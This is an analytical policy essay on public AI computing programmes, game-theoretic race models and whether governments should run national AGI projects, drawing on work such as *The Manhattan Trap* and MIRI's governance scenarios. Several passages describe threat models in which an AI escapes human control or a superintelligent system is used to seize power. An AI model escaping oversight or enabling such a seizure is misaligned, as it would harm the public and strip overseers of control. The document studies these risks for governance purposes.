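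Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The record partly supports them. Meyer (2025) points out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services* that the founding aims already covered the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and the danger of humanity losing control of a superintelligence. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks. In a written statement the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government said dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. It promised to test open and closed models and to share the research with allies.

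Leaving out bias still narrowed the institute's stated purpose. If a model wrongly flags people from one ethnic group as likely to commit fraud, they now have less reason to expect the institute to investigate. Measuring the practical effect would require comparing the institute's projects before and after the change, because a topic can appear in a founding document but get little staff time.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition to the UK AI Security Institute* treated the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. The announced task was narrower, since assessing a model's dangers is different from putting it in a weapon. The concern is still reasonable, because a defence laboratory that learns how well a model can hack could use that knowledge for attack as well as defence.

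The institute tests other developers' models and does not try to build the most capable one. Its new remit narrows its role as a counterweight to AI companies, but does not bring the United Kingdom closer to a government project to build frontier AI.

The country's public supercomputing programme, the AI Research Resource, began with about £500 million for machines at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. Sitaraman and Parek report that researchers have used them for work on climate models, nuclear energy and medicine. Lack of money has been the main threat to the programme so far. The government cut funding after the 2024 election, then showed renewed interest in expanding the country's AI capabilities.

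Kyle's announcement also introduced a new Sovereign AI unit, which had negotiated an agreement with Anthropic. The two sides would look for ways to use AI in public services and scientific research, and the government wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies to help the economy grow. Despite its name, the unit was at that point arranging access to an American company's technology, which is much closer to outsourced provision than to a race for AGI.

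### Canada's two facilities

Canada has AI research institutes in several regions. According to Sitaraman and Parek, the institutes train researchers, support research and help businesses and governments adopt AI. They use public and private resources, and their work is civilian.

The Canadian government's plans include a public supercomputer for researchers and a secure facility for government work. This could protect both groups, since officials who need secrecy would not have to close part of the researchers' machine, as the defence department did at the invented Lakeside centre.

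But both facilities can still belong to one programme, and an agency that runs both could supply the secure one with chips first. Real separation would require different operators, separate budgets and a public record of who uses each machine, and the existence of two facilities does not establish any of these. Canada therefore cannot yet count as an example of successful separation, though there is no evidence of drift either.

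### China's many state investments

The Chinese state directs AI mostly through companies. Sitaraman and Parek report that national and local governments are an important source of venture capital for AI start-ups, and that the state keeps stakes in these firms as they grow. The state also has considerable influence over many of the largest technology companies. Business and government leaders often know one another from their time as students. Sitaraman and Parek think these ties have helped China develop chips and computing power quickly and keep developers' aims close to those of national leaders.

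The Chinese government also decides where computing power goes. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, it wants data centres in the sparsely populated west, so that the economic benefits reach beyond the eastern cities where most of the data comes from. New York State followed a similar regional policy when it put the computers of its university network, Empire AI, in Buffalo, partly for the hydropower and partly to spread the benefits beyond New York City.

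None of this is evidence of one central AGI project. Investors from many levels of government hold stakes in many companies. A central project would need a common goal and someone in charge of the researchers and chips. The USCC did not produce evidence of one either, and Leicht saw little sign of securitisation in China in early 2025.

A secret project remains possible, and it might be easier to organise in China than in the United States, because officials could ask partly state-owned companies to pool their staff and machines. But this does not show that China has started one.

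China is also a poor example of mission drift, because the state did not first promise an independent civilian service and then withdraw it. Its programme relied on state direction from early on. A government that holds shares in a company can use them to ask for civilian or military work, so the question for China is how the state uses its influence.

### Independence and the race to AGI

A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers can stop once it has a good enough alternative, whereas one racing to AGI cannot. Both may begin by ordering the same chips, so we cannot tell which aim a government has from a large purchase alone.

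| Programme | Purpose | Users | Who runs it | Independence or race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU supercomputers and gigafactories | Research, industry and large AI models, with a growing defence role | Researchers, companies, public authorities | EuroHPC, with consortia for the gigafactories | Independence, plus a wish to lead in innovation |
| UK AI Research Resource | Scientific research | Researchers across the country | Universities, with public money | Less dependence on one chip maker |
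| UK AI Security Institute | Study of serious AI risks | Policymakers and allied governments | The science and technology department | Neither |
| Canada's research institutes | Training, research and help with adoption | Researchers, businesses, governments | The institutes | No sign of a race |
| China's investments | Domestic chips, computing and models | Chinese companies | National and local governments | Strong state direction, but no evidence of a central AGI project |

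The EU's gigafactories are the most ambitious of these. Ministers wrote in the preamble to the January 2026 law that regions able to build and use the next frontier models would lead in global innovation. The law allows free computing time for European projects that develop open frontier models. An EU-wide competition would select the projects, and public authorities, scientists and businesses would be able to use the results.

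This goes beyond wanting a backup supplier, but it is not a state frontier project. The preamble does not mention AGI, and a government that wanted to keep a secret lead would not promise to share its models. The scale also suggests an effort to catch up, since a gigafactory would have somewhat more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the xAI cluster had when it began in 2024.

Most of the other European rules concern independence. The company or institution that represents a gigafactory's consortium must be headquartered in the EU and under European control. EuroHPC is to use European suppliers as far as possible and can exclude foreign participants that threaten the EU's security.

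The British designers of Dawn, the supercomputer in Cambridge, sought a more modest kind of independence when they chose Intel's chips. Nvidia's programming software ties its users to Nvidia's chips, while Intel's open-source alternative also works on chips from other makers. Intel is American too, so the choice reduced dependence on one company but not on the United States.

### What the civilian programmes have in common

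Britain's supercomputers, Japan's public cloud, IndiaAI and Canada's research institutes show no clear drift toward defence. Ownership and legal form do not explain this, because they vary among the four countries. Japan's system is public, for example, while India's government rents computing power from companies. A written civilian rule does not explain it either, because the EU had one and its lawmakers made exceptions to it.

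These four programmes all serve many people outside the government, who would notice if they lost access. They are also far from the frontier, which makes them less attractive to security agencies.

The second feature may matter more than the first. EuroHPC also had many outside users, and lawmakers gave its machines a defence role while planning much larger ones. But the EU was responding to a war on its borders, and there are too few cases to tell whether the war or the larger machines mattered more. Much of the evidence about Japan, India and Canada dates from May 2025, so it cannot rule out later changes.

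EuroHPC's older supercomputers could help distinguish between these explanations. They are mainly suited to mid-sized AI models, but the EU can claim time on them for defence. If military projects end up using much of that time, it would suggest that a public machine's small size does little to keep it civilian.

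## Does a state project add a competitor or replace one?

Several companies are already trying to build frontier AI. A government project could compete with them or absorb them, and these options have nearly opposite effects on a race, in which each developer gains by finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety. People who argue about "a government AGI project" do not always make clear which option they mean.

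### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the government does | Developers at the frontier | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state developer | Builds its own frontier lab while the companies carry on | One more | None in public view |
| Merged project | Brings leading companies into a single project | Fewer | Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| Customer or funder | Pays companies through contracts or subsidies | Usually the same | The USCC's 2024 recommendation |
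| Lagging public lab | Trains useful models well short of the best | The same | Barcelona's Alia model |

Real programmes combine these arrangements. The Genesis Mission is mostly a customer and funder, but its planned open-weight model would also make it a lagging public lab. Programmes can also change over time. The Lakeside centre, an invented example, started as a modest public lab and ended as a state developer trying to beat everyone.

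### How the race model works

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' systems do no harm.

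A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds another team winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the second team decides whether to challenge.

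1. To win, the second team needs the higher score, so it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of success is then also just below s − Δ, and so is its expected payoff.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

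The leader's safety is thus the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. They point out that at this level of safety, the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

### What each arrangement does to the risk

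In an invented race between three companies, the leader has a capability of 1.0, the second company 0.6 and the third 0.4, and enmity is 0.8. The lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The second company could win only by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, and winning that way would be worth just under 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the second company has no reason to challenge.

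| What the government does | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Starts its own lab with a capability of 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Runs a public lab with a capability of 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Merges the top two companies | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Merges them, and the remaining rivalry turns bitter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |

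The public lab makes no difference to the risk until it passes the second company at 0.6, because the leader worries only about the team directly behind it. From there, every further gain of 0.1 adds 12.5 percentage points to the risk, which reaches 100 per cent when the lab draws level with the leader. The risk falls again if the lab overtakes the leader, but the lab would have to be 0.4 ahead of the old leader to bring it back to 50 per cent. A public lab whose mission drifts towards the frontier would have to pass through this range of higher risk, however safe it meant to be once ahead.

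The effect of a merger depends on which companies merge. If the second and third companies merged instead and reached 0.8 together, the lead would shrink to 0.2 and the risk would rise to 75 per cent. Merging the top two lowers the risk even if the remaining rival becomes as hostile as possible, because a leader ahead by 0.6 can always keep a safety level of 0.6 without losing to a rival that takes no precautions. But if enmity rose to 1 and the rival also gained 0.1 in capability, the risk would return to 50 per cent, so the benefit depends on how others respond.

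The same government funding could raise or lower the risk, depending on which company receives it. A contract that raised the second company's capability by 0.2 would increase the risk to 75 per cent, while one that raised the leader's by 0.2 would cut it to 25 per cent. This complicates the case for using public money to strengthen competition, as Sitaraman and Pascal want, because in this model a strong competitor close behind the leader makes it cut corners.

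In the model, a minimum safety standard is one of two ways to reduce the risk without a merger. Armstrong and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from their assumptions. If no team could set its safety below 0.35, the leader could choose 0.75, because the second company could not cut its safety far enough to catch up. The risk would be 25 per cent, the same as after the merger. A government that buys from all the leading labs could write such a standard into its contracts, though it would bind only the labs that wanted the contracts.

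The other way is to lower enmity. At the original lead of 0.4, lowering enmity from 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the risk from 50 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Shared ownership might also help, because an investor with shares in two labs has less reason to care which one wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies develop AGI under a government framework, with shareholders from many countries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model with the same payoffs and gives a formula in which the average payoff rises in proportion to safety. The companies in the example would therefore do twice as well on average with a completely safe winner as they do when the risk is 50 per cent, but they cut corners on safety because each fears that another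 will do so first.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, single out two assumptions as extreme, one of which is that a team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win. In their own model luck also matters, so cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by less, and teams generally cut it less. A state lab just behind the leader would then probably still add risk, but less than the jump from 50 to 87.5 per cent.

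They also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can also do harm, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because weaker teams take more risks and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful. In that case, a public lab far behind the frontier can't be assumed harmless, and its own precautions matter.

A state project would probably be secret, and the models differ on whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average risk of 37.5 per cent in that case, 59 per cent when all capabilities are public, and 63 per cent when each team knows only its own. A classified project resembles the last case, since its staff know how good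 their system is and outsiders do not. Private knowledge can be safer than public knowledge where skill counts for more than risk-taking. But Emery and colleagues show that this advantage disappears in races where luck plays a moderate part, because teams that can see they are far apart have less reason to cut corners.

The original model also treats a state lab as another team that will cut safety whenever that is to its advantage. If the state lab with a capability of 0.9 committed to complete safety and everyone believed it, its score would be −0.1, the leader could ignore it, and the risk would stay at 50 per cent. The danger from a new state developer comes from its willingness to cut corners. A project founded to beat a rival would struggle to make such a commitment credible.

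*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes into speed, but "cautious public entry" can improve the outcome in some circumstances. A University of Chicago article about the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study*, explains that a government-sponsored project designed for safety could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. It adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach.

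Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that when a single lab slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does. If labs are roughly level and the prize for winning is small compared with what the losers keep, the rivals speed up slightly instead. A careful state lab would therefore reduce the risk far less than a rule that bound every lab.

Gan also quantifies the effect of more competitors. His model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

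| Who is developing | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common limit on research speed | 69 months | 6% |

The differences between the levels matter more than the levels themselves, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. The pattern arises because each lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under a common limit, the labs accept the month if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing against two others requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the commercial prize, 0.5 from the lab's disregard for the harm that its speed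 does to the others, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience, which remains under the common limit.

With only one lab, the first two parts vanish. Gan's formula therefore implies that a single merged project with no rival abroad would go as slowly as three labs under a common limit. The absence of a foreign rival is a large assumption, because most people who want a merged project want it in order to beat China.

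*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of what happens when a rival remains. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fear of a disaster stops the second team from challenging. In the 2025 model, a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when each side compares moving first with letting the other move first. Both sides therefore race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. If this is right, merging the American companies would not change the incentive to race China.

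In all the models, another developer close to the front, with the same incentives as the rest, makes a race more dangerous. The models differ on whether a laggard is harmless, whether secrecy helps, and whether one careful developer changes how the others behave. We can't learn from any of them how strong the enmity between real labs is, or how far apart their capabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1.

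### Public budgets and private data centres

A new state lab would have to come close to the leading developers before it could have the effects of a close competitor. The four largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but at the projected 2026 rate these companies would spend more in a day than the $1.2 billion that the US administration requested for supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge in 2027. The €4.1 billion that the EU contributes to EuroHPC over several years would cover two or three days of their spending.

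The largest single sites show the same gap. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. Microsoft expects to finish a site in Wisconsin in 2028 with more than twice New Carlisle's present capacity. The estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements. About one in five may be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, but an error of that size would not close the gap.

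A public computer also falls behind quickly after it opens. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a public machine that equalled the record on its first day would have half the record capacity after seven months and about an eleventh after two years. Governments usually plan for supercomputers to last longer than that. Epoch AI also found that public computing capacity for AI was growing 1.8-fold a year while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. Companies' share of the total rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

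Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked when AGI might come within reach of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they estimated at about $80 billion a year. They assumed that only a few of the richest states could afford that and private companies could not, but four companies together now spend more than seven times as much.

The United States could still afford a frontier lab. Epoch AI notes that the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars each, so a budget of $100 billion a year could pay for at least one. But the government would have to decide to spend that much, and no public budget for AI research comes near it. A state developer started now would be a lagging public lab for some time.

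### Do public purchases add chips or divert them?

Government spending on computing does not necessarily increase the world's supply of chips. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes several kinds of public computing programme, from large machines in national laboratories to vouchers that researchers spend with commercial providers. A voucher pays for time on existing machines, so in the short run it changes who uses the chips but not how many there are. Over a few years, it may increase the supply if providers order more chips to meet the demand.

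When chip factories are at full capacity, a government that buys its own machine makes another customer wait for chips. The USCC's proposed DX rating would have made this explicit by putting some orders ahead of others. However, the customer who waits may not be a leading AI lab, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. A public purchase might delay a company's advertising system or a bank's cloud contract without affecting competition among the leading labs.

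Public money does not always buy publicly owned chips. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects supported by governments outside the United States. Companies appear to own most of these machines, according to Epoch AI. A government that funds such a project may therefore be helping a private firm to expand.

Ownership of computing power also complicates a merger. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A government that took over both labs would get their researchers, code and models, but it would still need the cloud companies to keep supplying the chips. Epoch AI calculates that those four companies and Meta owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The cloud companies would have strong bargaining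 power unless the government was willing to compel them.

If the government instead gives existing labs more resources, the effect on safety depends on how many labs there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few labs, it can also make the result safer, because each lab has enough to spend on both speed and precautions. Beyond a critical number of labs, the same support makes a disaster more likely. At that point, labs race even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Subsidizing many small challengers, a normal industrial policy in other fields, is therefore the riskiest way to subsidize AGI development.

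### One project or several?

The most detailed proposal for combining developers is the US-led partnership of allied governments and companies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. He ranks the partnership, development left to companies, and a project run by one national government on seven qualities.

| Quality | Companies | One national government | US-led allied partnership |
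|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and he says experts do not agree. In them, a Manhattan Project for AI run by a single government comes first only on security and does worse than the companies on four of the seven. He expects several governments to check one another. Allies would also share the cost and bring things the United States lacks, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. His model is the F-35 fighter, which several countries paid for and Lockheed Martin built, though he admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

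The order of Belfield's steps creates a problem that the rankings do not show. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and only then "fold in remaining projects". Until that last step, it could be an additional developer. In the race model, it would be harmless as a small pilot and most dangerous when it had nearly caught up with the leader, shortly before it was due to replace its competitors. Belfield could answer that the companies would have less reason to race against the project because they would be partners from the start, but that works only if all the leading companies join early.

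The partnership might also absorb public AI. Belfield writes that it could either complement or replace national computing programmes such as NAIRR, Britain's AI Research Resource and EuroHPC. The difference would matter to researchers who now use those machines for climate models or medicine.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean weakly against merging Western AGI efforts into a single project. They accept that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside a single project can compete with one another and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also sometimes improves safety, and a single project would lose much of that benefit. Rival labs examine each other's systems for flaws, publish safety research to look responsible, and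 try to attract customers who want reliable products.

They find the effect on the race with China unclear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the US lead and give the project time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But bureaucracy might slow the project, China might respond with a larger effort of its own, and leaders who had justified the project by the need to win would find it hard to stop. The race model omits this last point because it assumes that whoever is ahead always uses a longer lead to be safer.

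The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is a more valuable target. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined would have been, it might have more staff and buildings to protect from spies.

Hadshar and Davidson lean against consolidating AI development into one project, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor with the skills and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could drop that requirement, whereas a company with real competitors has to keep selling to survive. Hadshar and Davidson hold this view tentatively, and are more confident that nobody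 should be sure consolidation would be good.

The race models give consolidation some support, since fewer developers near the front generally means less danger, but they give at least as much support to rules that bind every developer. In Gan's scenario, going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common speed limit on all three lowers it by 69. Supporters of a merger therefore need to explain why a government strong enough to take over the leading labs could not enforce a limit on them instead. They might reply that one site is easier to supervise than several, or that companies would evade a limit. Those are reasonable answers, but they concern enforcement and do not show that only a merger can end competition.

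### What a lagging public lab can still do

If a public lab far from the frontier doesn't change the race, it can still serve as a counterweight by offering an alternative for everyday work. A health ministry that can write its appointment letters with a public model can turn down a company's price increase, even if the public model isn't the best in the world. The public model is not a substitute when the ministry needs something that only a frontier model can do. For example, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model two years older would have been little help to an organisation that wanted to find flaws in its software as well as Mythos could.

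A lagging lab can also test other developers' models, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The weakness is that a company that shares its models voluntarily can stop. If the lab had a legal right of access and the power to delay a release, it could help enforce the kind of minimum standard that reduces risk in the race model. Otherwise, it can only publish its findings and hope that customers or legislators act on them.

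A state project that publishes its own research is unlikely to slow anyone down. Gan shows that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would advance at the pace set by a common limit. That result depends on the leaders publishing. A lagging lab mostly discovers things the leaders already know, so its papers help students, small companies and perhaps labs in the middle of the field. If they helped the second-placed lab catch up, the leader would feel more pressure.

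The faster AI progresses, the less a lab can lag behind and still do these jobs. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so the leader takes 15 months to make the first half of the period's progress and only three to make the second. By his equations, a public lab six months behind would be less than a third of the way along when the leader finished. Its model might still be good enough for appointment letters, but its staff would be testing a system far more capable than any they had built, with very little time to work out which tests to run.

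## How would rival states respond?

In the race model, merging the two leading American companies lowers the risk of disaster, but the benefit disappears if the remaining rival becomes both more hostile and more capable. Other governments, above all China's, might respond to a state frontier project by becoming both.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which appeared a month after the USCC's recommendation, makes the most systematic argument that a government project would backfire. It focuses on superintelligence because the military case for racing is clearest there. A country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it developed the technology first.

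They don't try to predict whether superintelligence is coming. They ask what someone has to believe in order to want a race, and find two assumptions:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, its capabilities must jump so fast that nobody can catch up, and it must be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If China did not understand this, it would have no reason to race, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.

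Katzke and Futerman then argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect three dangers.

The first is war. If American superintelligence would end China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, betting that the United States would not respond by starting a nuclear war. The United States could avoid this risk if China did not grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but its electricity use, construction and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win the race, in which case the United States would have no comfortable lead to use for safety work.

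If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, China keeps up at little cost. Security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows that people playing these roles can conclude that they should attack.

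Loss of control is another danger. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also destroy the country that built it, if that country could not control it. The assumed sudden jump in capability would make this more likely, because methods that controlled the previous system might fail on the new one and engineers would have very little time to invent others.

Finally, a successful project could damage the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people who controlled a system stronger than foreign armies would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and their own country's army, which would make a coup much easier.

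The argument applies only to people who hold both assumptions. It doesn't apply to Chessen and Martell, who doubt that AGI would be a "wonder weapon", but their doubt also removes the main reason to race. A different argument would be needed to answer a government that wanted to be first purely for economic growth.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman think rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Someone who accepts all three dangers could still think a race inevitable if they saw it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating on any agreement. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, with the American payoff first in each cell.

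| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Its best choice is therefore to do whatever China does, and the same is true for China. The situation is stable if both hold back or if both race.

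Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing, whether China holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). China reasons the same way, so both race and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back.

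In a trust dilemma, whether a state should hold back depends on how sure it is that the other will. Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is above 1/9. An American president would need to be only about 11 per cent sure that China would hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections and spying could work without being perfect.

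Katzke and Futerman also have to explain why arms control is so rare if it is so useful. They cite political scientists who found that inspections often reveal too little to build trust or enough to endanger the inspected country. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and when the technology is not yet part of everyday life. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), suggests combining intelligence on energy use with outside auditors and controls built into chips.

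### What could go wrong with the trust dilemma

The 11 per cent figure depends on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. In the table, that outcome is worth 0, barely worse than the 1 that each side gets from a mutual race. But a state that puts survival first would regard being at a rival's mercy as a catastrophe. If that outcome is worth −20 and the other numbers stay the same, the United States needs to be about 72 per cent sure that China will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is nearly as catastrophic, since it may end in war or loss of control. If a mutual race is worth −19, the required confidence falls back to 11 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether racing protects a country from the disaster it fears.

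Leaders and citizens may also rank the outcomes differently. Citizens who fear a coup might give winning the race a value of 2, while a president who expected to control the winning system might give it 12. The citizens would then face a trust dilemma, but the president, who makes the decision, would face a prisoner's dilemma. This objection is awkward for Katzke and Futerman because the third danger they identify, the concentration of power at home, is what an ambitious leader might want. Companies may also press on for profit even when both governments would rather wait.

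Verification might fail too. AI may improve gradually from useful products to superintelligence, with no clear line between a commercial data centre and a forbidden one. A determined government could also hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already used a lot of power. Today's largest training sites would be hard to hide this way, but Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make an agreement harder to check.

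### The case for racing anyway

Supporters of a national project reasonably reply that China might race to develop advanced AI whatever the United States does. Military leaders want the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a Manhattan Project for AI but also considers a voluntary halt implausible. Without a reliable way to verify a halt, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

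Racing unnecessarily is also easier to correct than stopping by mistake. A country that races can slow down later, at least in principle, but one that stops and then discovers a hidden Chinese project may never recover the lost months. A USCC commissioner drew a similar lesson from history when the recommendation came out, telling Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. If someone is going to build superintelligence, a government that cares about safety might reasonably prefer to be well ahead so that it has time to test it.

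Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could decide to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, despite a 10 per cent risk to human survival.

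The example leaves out war, however. If going ahead also brought a separate 15 per cent chance of a war as bad as the other outcomes, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to below 10 per cent would also make holding back safer. The case for racing is strongest if China's choice is already fixed, and much weaker if an American project would make a Chinese one more likely.

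### A "US National Project"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "US National Project" with three alternatives. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. In the national project scenario, the US government takes increasing control of domestic AI, tries to stop other countries from advancing, and uses AI to speed up its own AI research. It might then use the resulting AI to gain military dominance.

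Their ratings of the risks are as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher already favour a halt, but the difference between their "high" and "medium" ratings for war is relevant to how rivals would respond. They expect a national project to alarm other countries, which might join the race or threaten to sabotage the project. In their view, private companies developing similar AI would look more like business as usual, and the US government would not be openly signalling that it meant to disempower China.

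This difference might not last. A superintelligent system would threaten China whether a company or a government had built it, especially if the government could take it over. A state project would still send a clearer signal of hostile intent, and by pooling the country's chips it could also shorten the time China had to react.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

- The United States loses its lead.
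- Terrorists or rogue states obtain the technology.
- War breaks out, or rivals sabotage the work.
- The project runs out of chips, or its methods stop improving.
- The AI escapes human control.
- Superintelligence does not produce a decisive military advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence survives.
- Someone uses the AI to seize power, or fear of such abuse stops the government from using it.

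Any one of these would defeat the project's aims. If each had only an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, for example, the project would succeed less than half the time.

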